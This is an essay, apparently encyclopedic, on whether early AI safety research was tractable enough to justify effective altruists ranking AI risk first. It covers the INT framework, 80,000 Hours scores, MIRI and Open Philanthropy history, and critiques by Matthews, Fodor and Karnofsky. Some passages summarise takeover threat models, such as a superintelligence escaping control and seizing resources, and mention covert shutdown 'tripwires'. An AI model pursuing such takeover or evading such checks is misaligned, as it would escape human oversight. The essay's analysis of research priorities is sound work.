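# Whether early AI safety research was tractable enough to justify top priority

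## The claim that AI risk deserved top priority, and the research behind it

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where money or a career will do the most good. During the 2010s, many of them came to think that the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deserved priority over every other problem. They argued that the stakes were enormous, that hardly anyone was working on the problem, and that extra work would reduce the danger. Critics disputed the last claim. Working on a vast, neglected problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows what to do about it, and critics said that in the early years nobody could name a piece of research likely to make a future AI system safer. If the critics were right, supporters had argued that the problem was large but only assumed that work would reduce it.

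### Causes, criteria and top priority

*A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines a cause as a set of opportunities for making a difference, where the people working on them tend to share knowledge, skills and core values. A cause in this sense is broader than a charity or a project. Examples are global health, immigration reform, ending factory farming and reducing risks from AI.

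Effective altruists compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, or INT. Importance is how much better the world becomes if people make progress. Neglectedness, which 80,000 Hours at first called uncrowdedness, concerns whether others have already taken the best opportunities. Tractability is whether extra effort would get anywhere. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a branch of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

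Two of 80,000 Hours' examples show how an important cause can still be a bad choice. Pushing a paramedic aside to give CPR yourself achieves nothing, because somebody competent is already doing it. A perpetual-motion machine would supply free energy forever, but trying to build one is worthless because the machine is impossible. 80,000 Hours also counted a cause as intractable if progress would be welcome but "we've got no idea how to do it". The dispute over AI risk has mostly been about this milder objection. Nobody had shown that safe AI was impossible, but it was hard to say where to begin. Not knowing where to begin is a reason to doubt that a problem is tractable, but it is also a reason to do research, which is the usual way to find out what to do, provided that the research can get started.

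The strict 2013 test for tractability required well-defined interventions with strong reasons to expect them to work: trial data, a theory that experts widely accept, or a track record in related areas. AI safety had little of any of these, and 80,000 Hours' first ranking of causes, in *Which cause is most effective?*, reflected this. The ranking included AI only as part of a group of global catastrophic risks, alongside pandemics, asteroids and nuclear weapons. The group scored 4 out of 5 for importance, 5 for uncrowdedness and 2 for tractability, which the staff called its main weakness. Two other causes on the list of eleven also scored 2 for tractability, and none scored lower. Global health scored 5 for tractability and 2 for importance. The charity described all these numbers as informed guesses, and it preferred research into priorities and the promotion of effective altruism itself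 to direct work on catastrophic risks.

AI did not start at the top of the movement's published rankings. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the organisation decided to rank AI first in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, summarises that year's scores, which rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest-rated of ten areas. Robert Wiblin's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours put spending on it at $10 million a year and estimated that doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%. The 1% figure is a judgement, and nobody had evidence for it comparable to the randomised trials that support malaria nets.

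Some people had put AI first well before the rankings did, for a different reason. Karnofsky (2016) recalled meeting supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main organisation in the field. Most of them argued roughly that the goal mattered so much that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. On that argument, tractability hardly matters, because any chance above zero is enough. Karnofsky rejected the argument and noted that MIRI's most prominent figures did too. They thought people should give only if they found the organisation and its arguments strong.

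"Top priority" also meant slightly different things to different people. For a careers adviser, it was the problem where one more person would do the most good, even if most people should work on something else. For a foundation, it could be a matter of staff time. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger bet on AI than on any other focus area, chiefly in senior staff hours and not necessarily in dollars. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and "reasonable" on tractability, which he said had long been his biggest reservation. He thought reasonable tractability was enough given the other two ratings. This claim is more modest than the one critics sometimes had in view, because it needs only a fair chance that some of the work would help.

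### Safety research before deep learning

Today's leading AI systems come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. The people who first worried about AI safety had no such systems to experiment on, so their research consisted of essays and philosophical argument, and later some mathematics. They imagined a future machine far more intelligent than any person, which would choose its actions to maximise a fixed goal, and they asked how its builders could give it a goal that humans could live with. They called a machine with such a goal a "Friendly AI".

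Much of the early work came from one small organisation, MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's explanation of a later grant, the institute for several years mainly publicised AI risk. Its staff wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy also found that the institute was writing in depth in 2001 about value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match human values, and believed that very few others gave the subject much attention at the time.

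Technical work was scarcer. When Karnofsky (2011) asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing, the first item was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on topics such as diet and nutrition. The institute's 2009 budget was $541,080, and it lost $118,803 to theft that year. As late as October 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, said his next task was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook (transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). An outsider who wanted to help then would have had trouble finding out what to work on.

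In an interview with GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a backer of the institute, gave one example of what supporters hoped the research would produce. He wanted "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that an advanced AI would not notice and that would shut it down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He added that it was hard to say what such tools were worth because nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

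In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to technical research. Its programme, agent foundations, was a theoretical study of how an ideal AI system should reason, decide and remain correctable. The researchers worked with proofs and simplified models, and hoped that theory could advance ahead of engineering. A project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* compares such work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could launch a rocket into space.

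The research effort stayed small. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in slightly less. Nate Soares, its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Hardly any of the staff had hands-on experience of machine learning, the field that includes deep learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on strategy. In 2016 Karnofsky counted only a few organisations devoted to the risks, most with ties to effective altruism. He saw little overlap between their staff and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research.

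### From the 2012 critique to the 2017 grant

The events that the later argument keeps coming back to fall within about five years.

- May 2012: Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained on the discussion site LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, and would raise that risk if it had any. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not answered in clear writing.
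- 2013: The Singularity Institute became MIRI and made technical research its main business.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that volunteers ran, held a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round and 37 projects won funding. As Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains, the funder added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone without money.
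- 2016: Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority and commissioned reviews of MIRI's technical work. Despite strong reservations about the research, it gave MIRI $500,000. In May MIRI had announced a new agenda on machine learning, to run alongside agent foundations.
- October 2017: Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, the award recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). MIRI (2017) called it by far the largest contribution it had ever received.

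The 2015 grants changed the field more than their size suggests. Open Philanthropy regarded them as the first that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety. The winners included projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, on AI systems that explain their decisions, and on human control of autonomous weapons. From then on, people could say what AI safety work to fund without starting with MIRI. But Open Philanthropy thought the biggest risk of its grant was that the research might contribute nothing useful to AI safety, and that the same risk applied to the whole field at the time. It also noticed that deep learning was under-represented among the funded projects, possibly because some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn.

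Karnofsky was first MIRI's best-known critic and later the head of the foundation that became its largest donor. His view of the AI problem did shift, and by 2016 he had come to believe that useful technical work was possible. His doubts about MIRI's research shifted much less. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2017 grant, it was still sceptical of the value of that research on balance. He could hold both positions because whether useful work was possible and whether MIRI was doing it were separate questions.

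### The cause and the agenda

The tractability of the cause is how far extra work of any kind would reduce the risk from advanced AI. Such work includes technical research of every school, policy analysis and training people who might do better work later. The tractability of an agenda is how far extra work on one research programme, such as agent foundations, would reduce the same risk.

From early on, Karnofsky judged AI risk as a cause separately from the work being done on it. On GiveWell's blog in 2010, he accepted that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but denied in the same passage that the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. In a section of his 2012 critique, he argued that caring about a cause and finding only one organisation working on it was not a good reason to fund that organisation. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their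 money in a fund and wait. In 2016, Open Philanthropy called AI risk an "outstanding cause" on the same page that reported its doubts about MIRI's agenda. 80,000 Hours had warned in general terms that a promising cause can contain useless interventions and that an unpromising cause can contain a very good one.

People repeatedly confused the case for AI safety research with the case for MIRI, which for many years was one of the few groups doing technical work on the problem. Anyone who asked whether research could reduce the risk had little to examine besides MIRI's output, and could easily mistake a verdict on one institute's programme for a verdict on the whole cause. Supporters made the reverse mistake when they inferred the institute's merits from the size of the danger.

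If one research agenda works, the cause is tractable to at least that extent, but if it fails, another approach may still work. How worrying that failure is depends on how good the alternatives are. In 2012 few alternatives were in sight, so a poor opinion of the institute's research was a fairly strong reason to doubt that money could do much. By 2016 that opinion was a weaker reason for doubt, because a funder could support other researchers with other ideas.

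A workable research agenda is a set of questions that researchers can make progress on now and whose answers would plausibly make later AI systems safer. Open Philanthropy considered both progress and relevance when it examined MIRI's work. The cause can do without a workable agenda for a while if money spent today produces people who will find one. Karnofsky relied partly on this argument in 2016. He wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks, and thought this could be valuable even if none of their early work proved useful. He added that growing the field would go best if those people were doing good and plausibly useful work in the meantime.

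## How tractability enters the ranking of causes

Karnofsky thought in 2016 that reasonable tractability was enough because AI risk was so important and so neglected. This assumes that a cause's strength on one criterion can make up for its weakness on another. It can in the version of INT that effective altruists came to use, because that version multiplies the three criteria together.

### The formula

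INT started as a checklist. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours later presented as its own way of comparing problems. He defined the criteria so that their product is what a donor wants to know:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

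The brackets are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. "Share of problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "Proportional increase in resources" also cancels, between tractability and neglectedness, which leaves good done per extra dollar. The neglectedness bracket can be calculated from a cause's current funding. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase for a cause that receives $10 million a year, and a 0.01% increase for one that receives $1 billion.

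The formula is true by definition, so people can only argue about the numbers they put into it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines tractability as the share of the remaining problem that people would expect to solve by doubling direct effort. The charity says this is typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires predicting the future, whereas current spending and harm can be measured. When a problem needs new techniques, the score is usually a judgement call.

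This definition replaced a qualitative score. 80,000 Hours explained that doubling the effort on a problem might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only another 1% where it is slow. Long shots count at their expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as a certain 10% reduction. That made a large difference to AI risk, which had little of the evidence that the 2013 test required. Under the new definition, anyone willing to make an estimate could give it a score without that evidence.

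80,000 Hours puts the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds them instead of multiplying. A cause gets 8 points for tractability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 4 points for 1%, and the minimum of 0 points for 0.01%. If nobody can do anything about a problem, its tractability is zero and the product should be zero too, but on the points scale the problem still gets its full score for importance and neglectedness. The best and worst tractability scores differ by a factor of 10,000, while importance scores span a factor of 100 million. 80,000 Hours does not simply follow the totals, and warns that different assumptions can greatly change them.

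### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

To estimate tractability when there is no evidence, Cotton-Barratt considered problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, where nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. He assumed that each problem is solved once total spending reaches some threshold, and that no part of it is solved before then. Someone who has no idea where the threshold lies might spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then log(z/x) / log(y/x).

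Every doubling of spending therefore adds the same chance of success, log 2 / log(y/x). Suppose the solution costs between $1 million and $10 billion. Each doubling then has a 7.5% chance of reaching it, whether spending goes from $2 million to $4 million or from $2 billion to $4 billion. These logarithmic returns are why neglect counts in a cause's favour. A dollar added to $10 million raises the chance of success ten times as much as a dollar added to $100 million.

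Oddly, under this model the chance that the next doubling of spending solves the problem rises to 10% if researchers have spent $10 million without success, because they have ruled out the cheap solutions. Failure never counts against the problem being solvable, because the model assumes that $10 billion would be enough. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point about a related distribution, under which every problem is certain to be solvable, even though some will turn out to be impossible.

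In a 2022 post listed on the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, Thomas Kwa argued that, "under certain assumptions", most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. He used logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Suppose a doubling solves 10% of one problem. If another problem were ten times less tractable, a doubling would solve only 1% of it, and solving a tenth would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the first would be solved after one doubling, and people rarely leave such problems unsolved. If this is right, tractability hardly matters next to importance and neglectedness, which can differ between causes by factors of many thousands.

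But the default assumption that each doubling of spending brings equal returns may not hold for a field without a workable agenda. It holds only once spending is in the range where success is possible. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for tasks with a large, predictable component, which cannot be finished with less money than that component requires. If much of AI safety consists of work on systems that do not exist yet, early funding may likewise come before success is possible. He also warned that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one sub-question. If so, answering the others would help very little, even if the field published steadily.

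For whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt reached logarithmic returns by another route. He assumed that a field has many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that a problem's difficulty is not strongly linked to the value of solving it, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Then each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit, whether researchers choose their problems well or badly. He added that the approximation can fail towards the beginning or end of a field. AI safety in 2012 was at the very beginning, and its supporters often described it as one enormous problem rather than many separate ones.

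Kwa's range, too, excludes problems that may be impossible and problems that nobody knows how to attack. Critics of early AI safety said the field belonged in the second group. The default is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about a problem, but using it when nobody has a plan ignores relevant evidence.

### The scores 80,000 Hours gave AI risk

80,000 Hours did not use the default for AI. In April 2016 it published its first profile of the problem, announced in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), and said that the main opportunity was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's actions and goals in line with human intentions. The scores below come from Wiblin's (2017) version, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*.

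| Criterion | Score | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 15 of 16 | 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 of 12 | $10 million a year |
| Tractability | 4 of 8 | Doubling the effort cuts the risk by around 1% |

A score of 4 out of 8 corresponds to 1%, the figure 80,000 Hours gave for problems where progress is slow and the bottom of Kwa's range, so it is less favorable than it may sound. The middle of the 1–10% range for the risk, on a logarithmic scale, is about 3%. Cutting a 3% risk by 1% lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 chances in 10,000, and would cost another $10 million a year. The rubric treats $10 million as equivalent to about 100 full-time staff, so one more person would lower the risk by roughly 3 in a million.

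To support the figure of 1%, rather than 0.1% or 10%, Wiblin argued that recent funding for technical research had already yielded significant results. He wrote that few of the technical issues had been resolved, but that researchers had a much clearer picture of how intelligent systems could go wrong, which he called the first step towards a solution. Work on strategy had begun to cover arms races and the risks of sharing research openly, and there was so little of it that a single paper could be a large contribution. He added that even if meaningful research were impossible for now, people could build a community that would be ready when progress became easier. He also listed "It could be very hard to solve" among the objections, and said that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

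These reasons suggest that the figure is above zero, but they do not support 1% in particular. Another of Wiblin's arguments comes close to double counting. He expected rapid early progress because few resources had gone into the work and the easiest discoveries remained. A small field already scores higher on neglectedness in the formula, so raising AI's tractability score for the same reason would credit it twice. 80,000 Hours warned that the informal version of INT is prone to this error. Most of the people Wiblin names as his interviewees also worked on AI risk or funded it, and people who have chosen a field are likely to think that it can make progress.

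Nobody could check the estimate afterwards either. Wiblin put spending at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017. At 1% per doubling, that tripling should have removed about 1.6% of the risk, which is far too little to detect when estimates of the risk ranged from 1% to 10%. By 2022, 80,000 Hours' profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 10% and 2020 spending at about $50 million. The estimated risk had not fallen as spending grew, but this isn't evidence that the work had failed, because AI had also advanced a great deal.

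Comparisons with other causes also depend on how broadly each cause is defined. 80,000 Hours notes that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole. Its 2016 comparison set AI risk, a fairly specific danger, against health in the developing world, a very broad field. The charity did not believe the real differences between problems were as large as its scores suggested.

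80,000 Hours now makes a less numerical case for AI. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* ranks the challenges of advanced AI first because of their scale, their urgency and "the promising but neglected opportunities to address them". The case for tractability now rests on particular opportunities, which a reader can examine one at a time. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* also added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, and progress against those would not depend on the success of any theory of ideal reasoning.

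### What a one-in-ten chance costs

The formula can account for the critics' doubt by including p, the probability that researchers can do useful work on AI risk now. Suppose the cause has a default tractability of 10% per doubling if they can, and zero if they cannot. Its expected tractability is then p × 10%. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy later assigned credences of a similar kind to MIRI's agenda. All the numbers in this table are invented.

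| Cause | Good done if solved | Yearly spending | p | Good done by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| AI risk, for an optimist | 1,000,000 | $10 million | 1 | 10,000 |
| AI risk, for a sceptic | 1,000,000 | $10 million | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Another existential risk | 1,000,000 | $20 million | 1 | 5,000 |

In the optimist's row, an extra $1 million raises spending by 10%, which solves about 1% of the problem and does 10,000 units of good. The sceptic divides that good by ten. AI risk still beats global poverty by a factor of 1,000, and p would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 before the two were level. The table also includes another existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. This risk, which might be an engineered pandemic, has the same stakes as AI. The sceptic's discount puts AI below it, because AI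 comes first only if p is above 0.5.

The argument from huge stakes can justify ranking AI above global poverty on very weak evidence of tractability, but it cannot justify ranking AI first, because other existential risks have huge stakes too. The ranking among these risks, including AI, depends on tractability and neglectedness. Someone who said in 2015 that AI deserved more money than malaria nets could be vague about what the money would do, but had to be specific to argue that AI deserved more than pandemic prevention.

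If the probability p that early AI safety research was possible at all is 0.1, the cause's score on 80,000 Hours' scale falls by two points. The charity treats a gap of three points or fewer between causes as a close call, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is four or more. Doubt this serious would therefore fall within its margin of error, but would still be enough to reorder the leading causes.

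The example is too harsh in treating money spent while research is impossible as worthless. Wiblin and Karnofsky both thought that such money could at least bring capable people into the field. If that is worth a fifth as much as useful research, the sceptic's multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.28 (0.1 plus a fifth of the remaining 0.9), and an extra $1 million does 2,800 units of good. That is still less than the same money would do if spent on the other existential risk. Finding out what p is also has value. 80,000 Hours points out that a problem nobody has worked on could easily prove more solvable than people think, and a modest trial might settle that. The case for a trial is strongest when spending is low, and it weakens if years of work leave p as uncertain as before.

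### Neglect as a sign that nothing can be done

Perhaps few people worked on AI safety because those who understood AI saw nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. Its example of a good reason is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of global ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a reader of 80,000 Hours' framework, goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement give neglect too much weight with very little justification.

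The expected-value reply is to lower p, the probability that useful work is possible, by as much as the neglect justifies. Suppose somebody starts at p = 0.5 and thinks a field this empty is four times more likely if useful work is impossible. Their p falls to 0.2, which cuts the value of the cause by a factor of 2.5. These numbers are also invented, but 80,000 Hours puts actual yearly spending on global health at about $300 billion, some 30,000 times what AI safety received. Neglect would be no advantage only if the emptiness of the field showed that AI risk was 30,000 times less tractable than global health.

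Neglect is stronger evidence that a problem is intractable when the people neglecting it understand the problem. Biologists know what ageing involves when they judge it too hard. Markets and governments may have ignored AI risk simply because future generations cannot pay or vote, which would not show whether research could succeed. In that case, the neglect is also temporary. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people should prefer earlier work on existential risks, other things being equal, because returns diminish and more people will join later. But other things may not be equal, since early work on AI may be less effective because it is early.

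A second form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies have their own reasons to build systems that do what users want, and some of what they learn will reduce catastrophic risk whether or not a donor pays for it. 80,000 Hours counts only people who say they are working on the problem in its neglectedness score, which can make a field look nearly empty. It says that a lower tractability score should make up for the omission of indirect effort. Wiblin does not say how far the 1% in his profile allows for this.

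### Made-up probabilities

In the summer of 2015, Vox journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists at Google's campus in California, which he described in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). In an extract that appears in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he wrote that people commonly answered his doubts about AI by saying that even "a very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk trumped global poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future. Matthews replied that one could defend just about anything with this argument.

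Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the numbers Matthews used to make the objection. Perhaps giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the probability that AI kills everybody by 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplied by 10⁵² lives, that is 10³⁵ lives saved in expectation. Or perhaps it lowers the probability by about 10⁻⁶⁶, in which case the donation saves far less than one life in expectation. Matthews did not believe anybody understood the risk well enough to tell which probability was closer to the truth, and he wrote that the probabilities were "literally just made up".

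Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, answered that even an invented number has to be believable. He imagined that a researcher wins the lottery twice, Trump and Sanders tie in the presidential election, and then, as the researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado sweeps him up, a meteorite strikes him and a terrorist bomb kills him. Alexander put the chance of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who puts the chance of a donation making the difference at 10⁻⁶⁶ is saying that this series of events is ten times more likely. He added that the AI risk movement generally agreed that arguments from tiny probabilities were shaky, and seldom used them.

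That rules out 10⁻⁶⁶ but does not support 1% per doubling. Wiblin's later scores imply that $1,000 lowers the risk by about 3 in 100 million, some three billion times Matthews's more generous figure, so the published case was far from the one Matthews heard at the conference. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey, 2015) borrows Wiblin's comparison with volunteers in an American presidential campaign. Each volunteer has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of swinging the result, and nobody calls volunteering irrational for that reason. The later scores imply that one extra AI safety worker has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, which is within the same range. But the volunteer's odds come from counts of votes and campaigners, while Wiblin's 1% came from judgement. The comparison therefore answers the objection that the probabilities are tiny, but not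 the objection that they were made up.

Carey also accused Matthews of mistaking uncertainty for scepticism. Someone who is unsure whether AI will be powerful should be near 50%, not near zero. This argument works well for claims about what AI will be like, but less well for the claim that a donation would help. When a commenter on Carey's piece asked for evidence of "a credible chance of altering the outcome", the person who replied admitted that this was harder. They listed some theoretical results on cooperation and decision theory, millions in donations, a popular book and meetings with governments. They conceded that none of these yet showed the path to friendly AI, but hoped that a young and fast-growing community would find one. Another reader called this problem the biggest bottleneck, and the reason not to put AI safety first.

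Matthews has since changed his mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he wrote that he had obviously been wrong to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist. By then he was working for the former Open Philanthropy. Most of what he retracts concerns the speed and importance of AI. He also credits several people he met in 2015 with very influential work, but commenters under the post asked whether companies would have done much of it anyway. In 2015 he had doubted both AI's importance and the tractability of safety research, and the people he disagreed with could have been right about importance without being right about tractability.

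### Work that makes things worse

Some people worried that work on AI safety could do harm, whereas the arguments so far assume that at worst it would achieve nothing. Matthews suspected that safety research was self-defeating, because it was hard to think of any way to tackle the problem except more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. Wiblin warned that policy work could easily do more harm than good, for instance by persuading governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals and so starting an arms race. Karnofsky had the same worry about the cause in general. One commenter on Matthews's 2026 essay suggested that early safety advocates had brought forward and sped up the race between AI companies, partly by helping OpenAI get founded, though the commenter had not looked into the history.

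If work can do harm, the tractability term can be negative. The formula can represent this, but the points scale cannot, because negative numbers have no logarithm. If a project has a 10% chance of reducing the risk and a 10% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected value is zero however large the stakes, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit. If, as in the sceptic's row of the table, there is a 10% chance of useful research, and the work does a little damage in the other 90% of cases, the project does more harm than good in expectation once that damage exceeds a ninth of the benefit. Higher stakes can make up for low tractability, but when tractability is negative they increase the expected harm.

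Carey answered that donors can choose which work to fund. Researchers can try to advance safety faster than they advance AI's general abilities, and others can work on forecasting or brief politicians. He thought it would be odd if all of these increased the danger and nobody could find anything safer. This is a good defence of the cause, provided that donors can tell which projects have a positive effect. It is a much weaker defence of any single agenda, whose supporters have to show that its own expected effect is positive. The projects least likely to speed up AI may also be less useful to the engineers who build it, because they may be the furthest from how those engineers work.

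## Whether safety can be studied before the technology exists

Carey's defence of the cause assumes that donors can find useful work to fund. Some critics thought that studying the safety of machines nobody yet knew how to build was hopeless, or at least premature, however large the danger. Their reasons differed, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Knowing how to control AI and knowing how to build it

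James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of five EA Forum posts from December 2018, argues against Bostrom's book. *Part 1* restates Bostrom's case as seven premises. The first four describe the danger. A machine far more capable than people will probably arrive within decades or centuries. It will probably gain an advantage that no government can overcome. It will use that advantage to take most of the resources in the reachable universe, and it will use them in ways that conflict with human values. The fifth premise, the tractability claim, is that safety work has a "non-trivial chance of noticeably reducing" the probability of this outcome. The last two are that such work therefore has exceptionally high expected value, and that effective altruists should put a large share of their resources wherever expected value is highest.

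Fodor also disputed the premises about the danger, but his case against the fifth premise would matter even if the danger were real. He began by saying that he knew of no significant technology whose behaviour people had accurately predicted, and whose safety they had ensured, before developing it. He argued that people come to understand a new technology gradually, by using it and running into its problems.

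Fodor then argued that safety research could not get ahead of AI research even in principle. To make an advanced AI safe, people would have to know how it reasons, how its goals form and change, and how it would behave in society. He could think of nothing else that someone who knew all this would need to learn to build the machine. He concluded that the safety problem is "AI-complete", meaning as hard as creating human-level AI, so nobody could realistically hope to solve it first.

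Fodor's remaining argument was against Bostrom's recommendation of "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Fodor pointed out that several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if discoveries depended mainly on individual genius or particular grants. He thought it more likely that a discovery comes soon after its prerequisites are in place. If so, donors cannot ensure that AI safety arrives before dangerous AI, because extra money pays for new applications and small improvements but cannot produce a missing idea. Funding the prerequisites doesn't help either, because they have prerequisites of their own.

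The argument about money is the weakest of the three. Simultaneous discoveries happen when several people are looking for the same thing, but AI safety in 2012 was such a small field that a question could become answerable years before anybody tried to answer it. Funding could shorten that delay. A list of simultaneous discoveries also leaves out whatever could have been found earlier if somebody had looked. And if Fodor were right that money can't change the order of inventions, safety research could hardly bring dangerous AI closer, which would remove one of the main worries about funding it.

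Fodor's argument about control is better, but it proves less than he needed. If full control of an AI requires everything needed to build one, nobody can finish the safety work first, but people might still be able to start it. Fodor's tractability premise, as he states it, requires only a decent chance of noticeably reducing risk, but his objections address the much stronger claim that people could ensure safety or substantially solve the problem in advance.

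A commenter on the forum similarly replied that early safety work can help without guaranteeing anything. The commenter agreed that the track record was poor, but thought this was because people had rarely tried to make a technology safe in advance. Fodor answered that he still could not see how people could understand a technology well enough to control it but not well enough to build it, though he accepted that this was not decisive. If the commenter is right that there have been few attempts, the track record is only weak evidence against early safety work, but supporters also have few successes to cite.

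### Untested theory and distant problems

Karnofsky's objections, from six years earlier, were narrower. He doubted that anyone could trust the kind of theory the Singularity Institute wanted to produce, or that anyone would use it. He did not claim that people can never study a machine's safety before building it.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent machine with a "Friendly" goal and had an argument for its safety that it believed was airtight. He also supposed that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the machine on, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, which are chances to try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong,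 that cryptographers still publish security proofs that are wrong, or that rest on a wrong definition of security, after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought this comparison understated the risk, because an AI might have a perfectly good goal but a flawed model of the world, and people might not notice the flaw until the machine had already made large changes to its surroundings.

He also expected better tools to overtake the theory. He called software like Google Maps a "tool" because it scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but doesn't drive the car. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that highly advanced AI could also work as a tool, and that people could use it to study safety and to test a goal before giving it to any agent. By then, earlier work on Friendliness would be "moot". The institute's distinction between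 friendly and unfriendly AI might also disappear, because programmers often judge how intelligent their software is by how helpful it is. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

In the 2011 conversation with Tallinn that GiveWell published, Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before the computer existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at a double-digit percentage. He felt like somebody with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing was much worse than starting at the wrong time. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and questioned the comparison of AI to a bomb that people had to defuse. He said the bomb might not exist or might look very different from what they imagined, and the steps they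 thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but he thought people who knew nothing about bombs were unlikely to come up with anything that would help a bomb squad.

Tallinn's comparison supports looking for a treatment, but it does not show that a particular treatment is worth paying for. A dying patient who takes an arbitrary drug may use up money and time that could have gone toward a better one. Karnofsky's position had a similar weakness, because he argued that predictions about technologies that do not yet exist are unreliable while confidently predicting that advanced AI would work as a tool.

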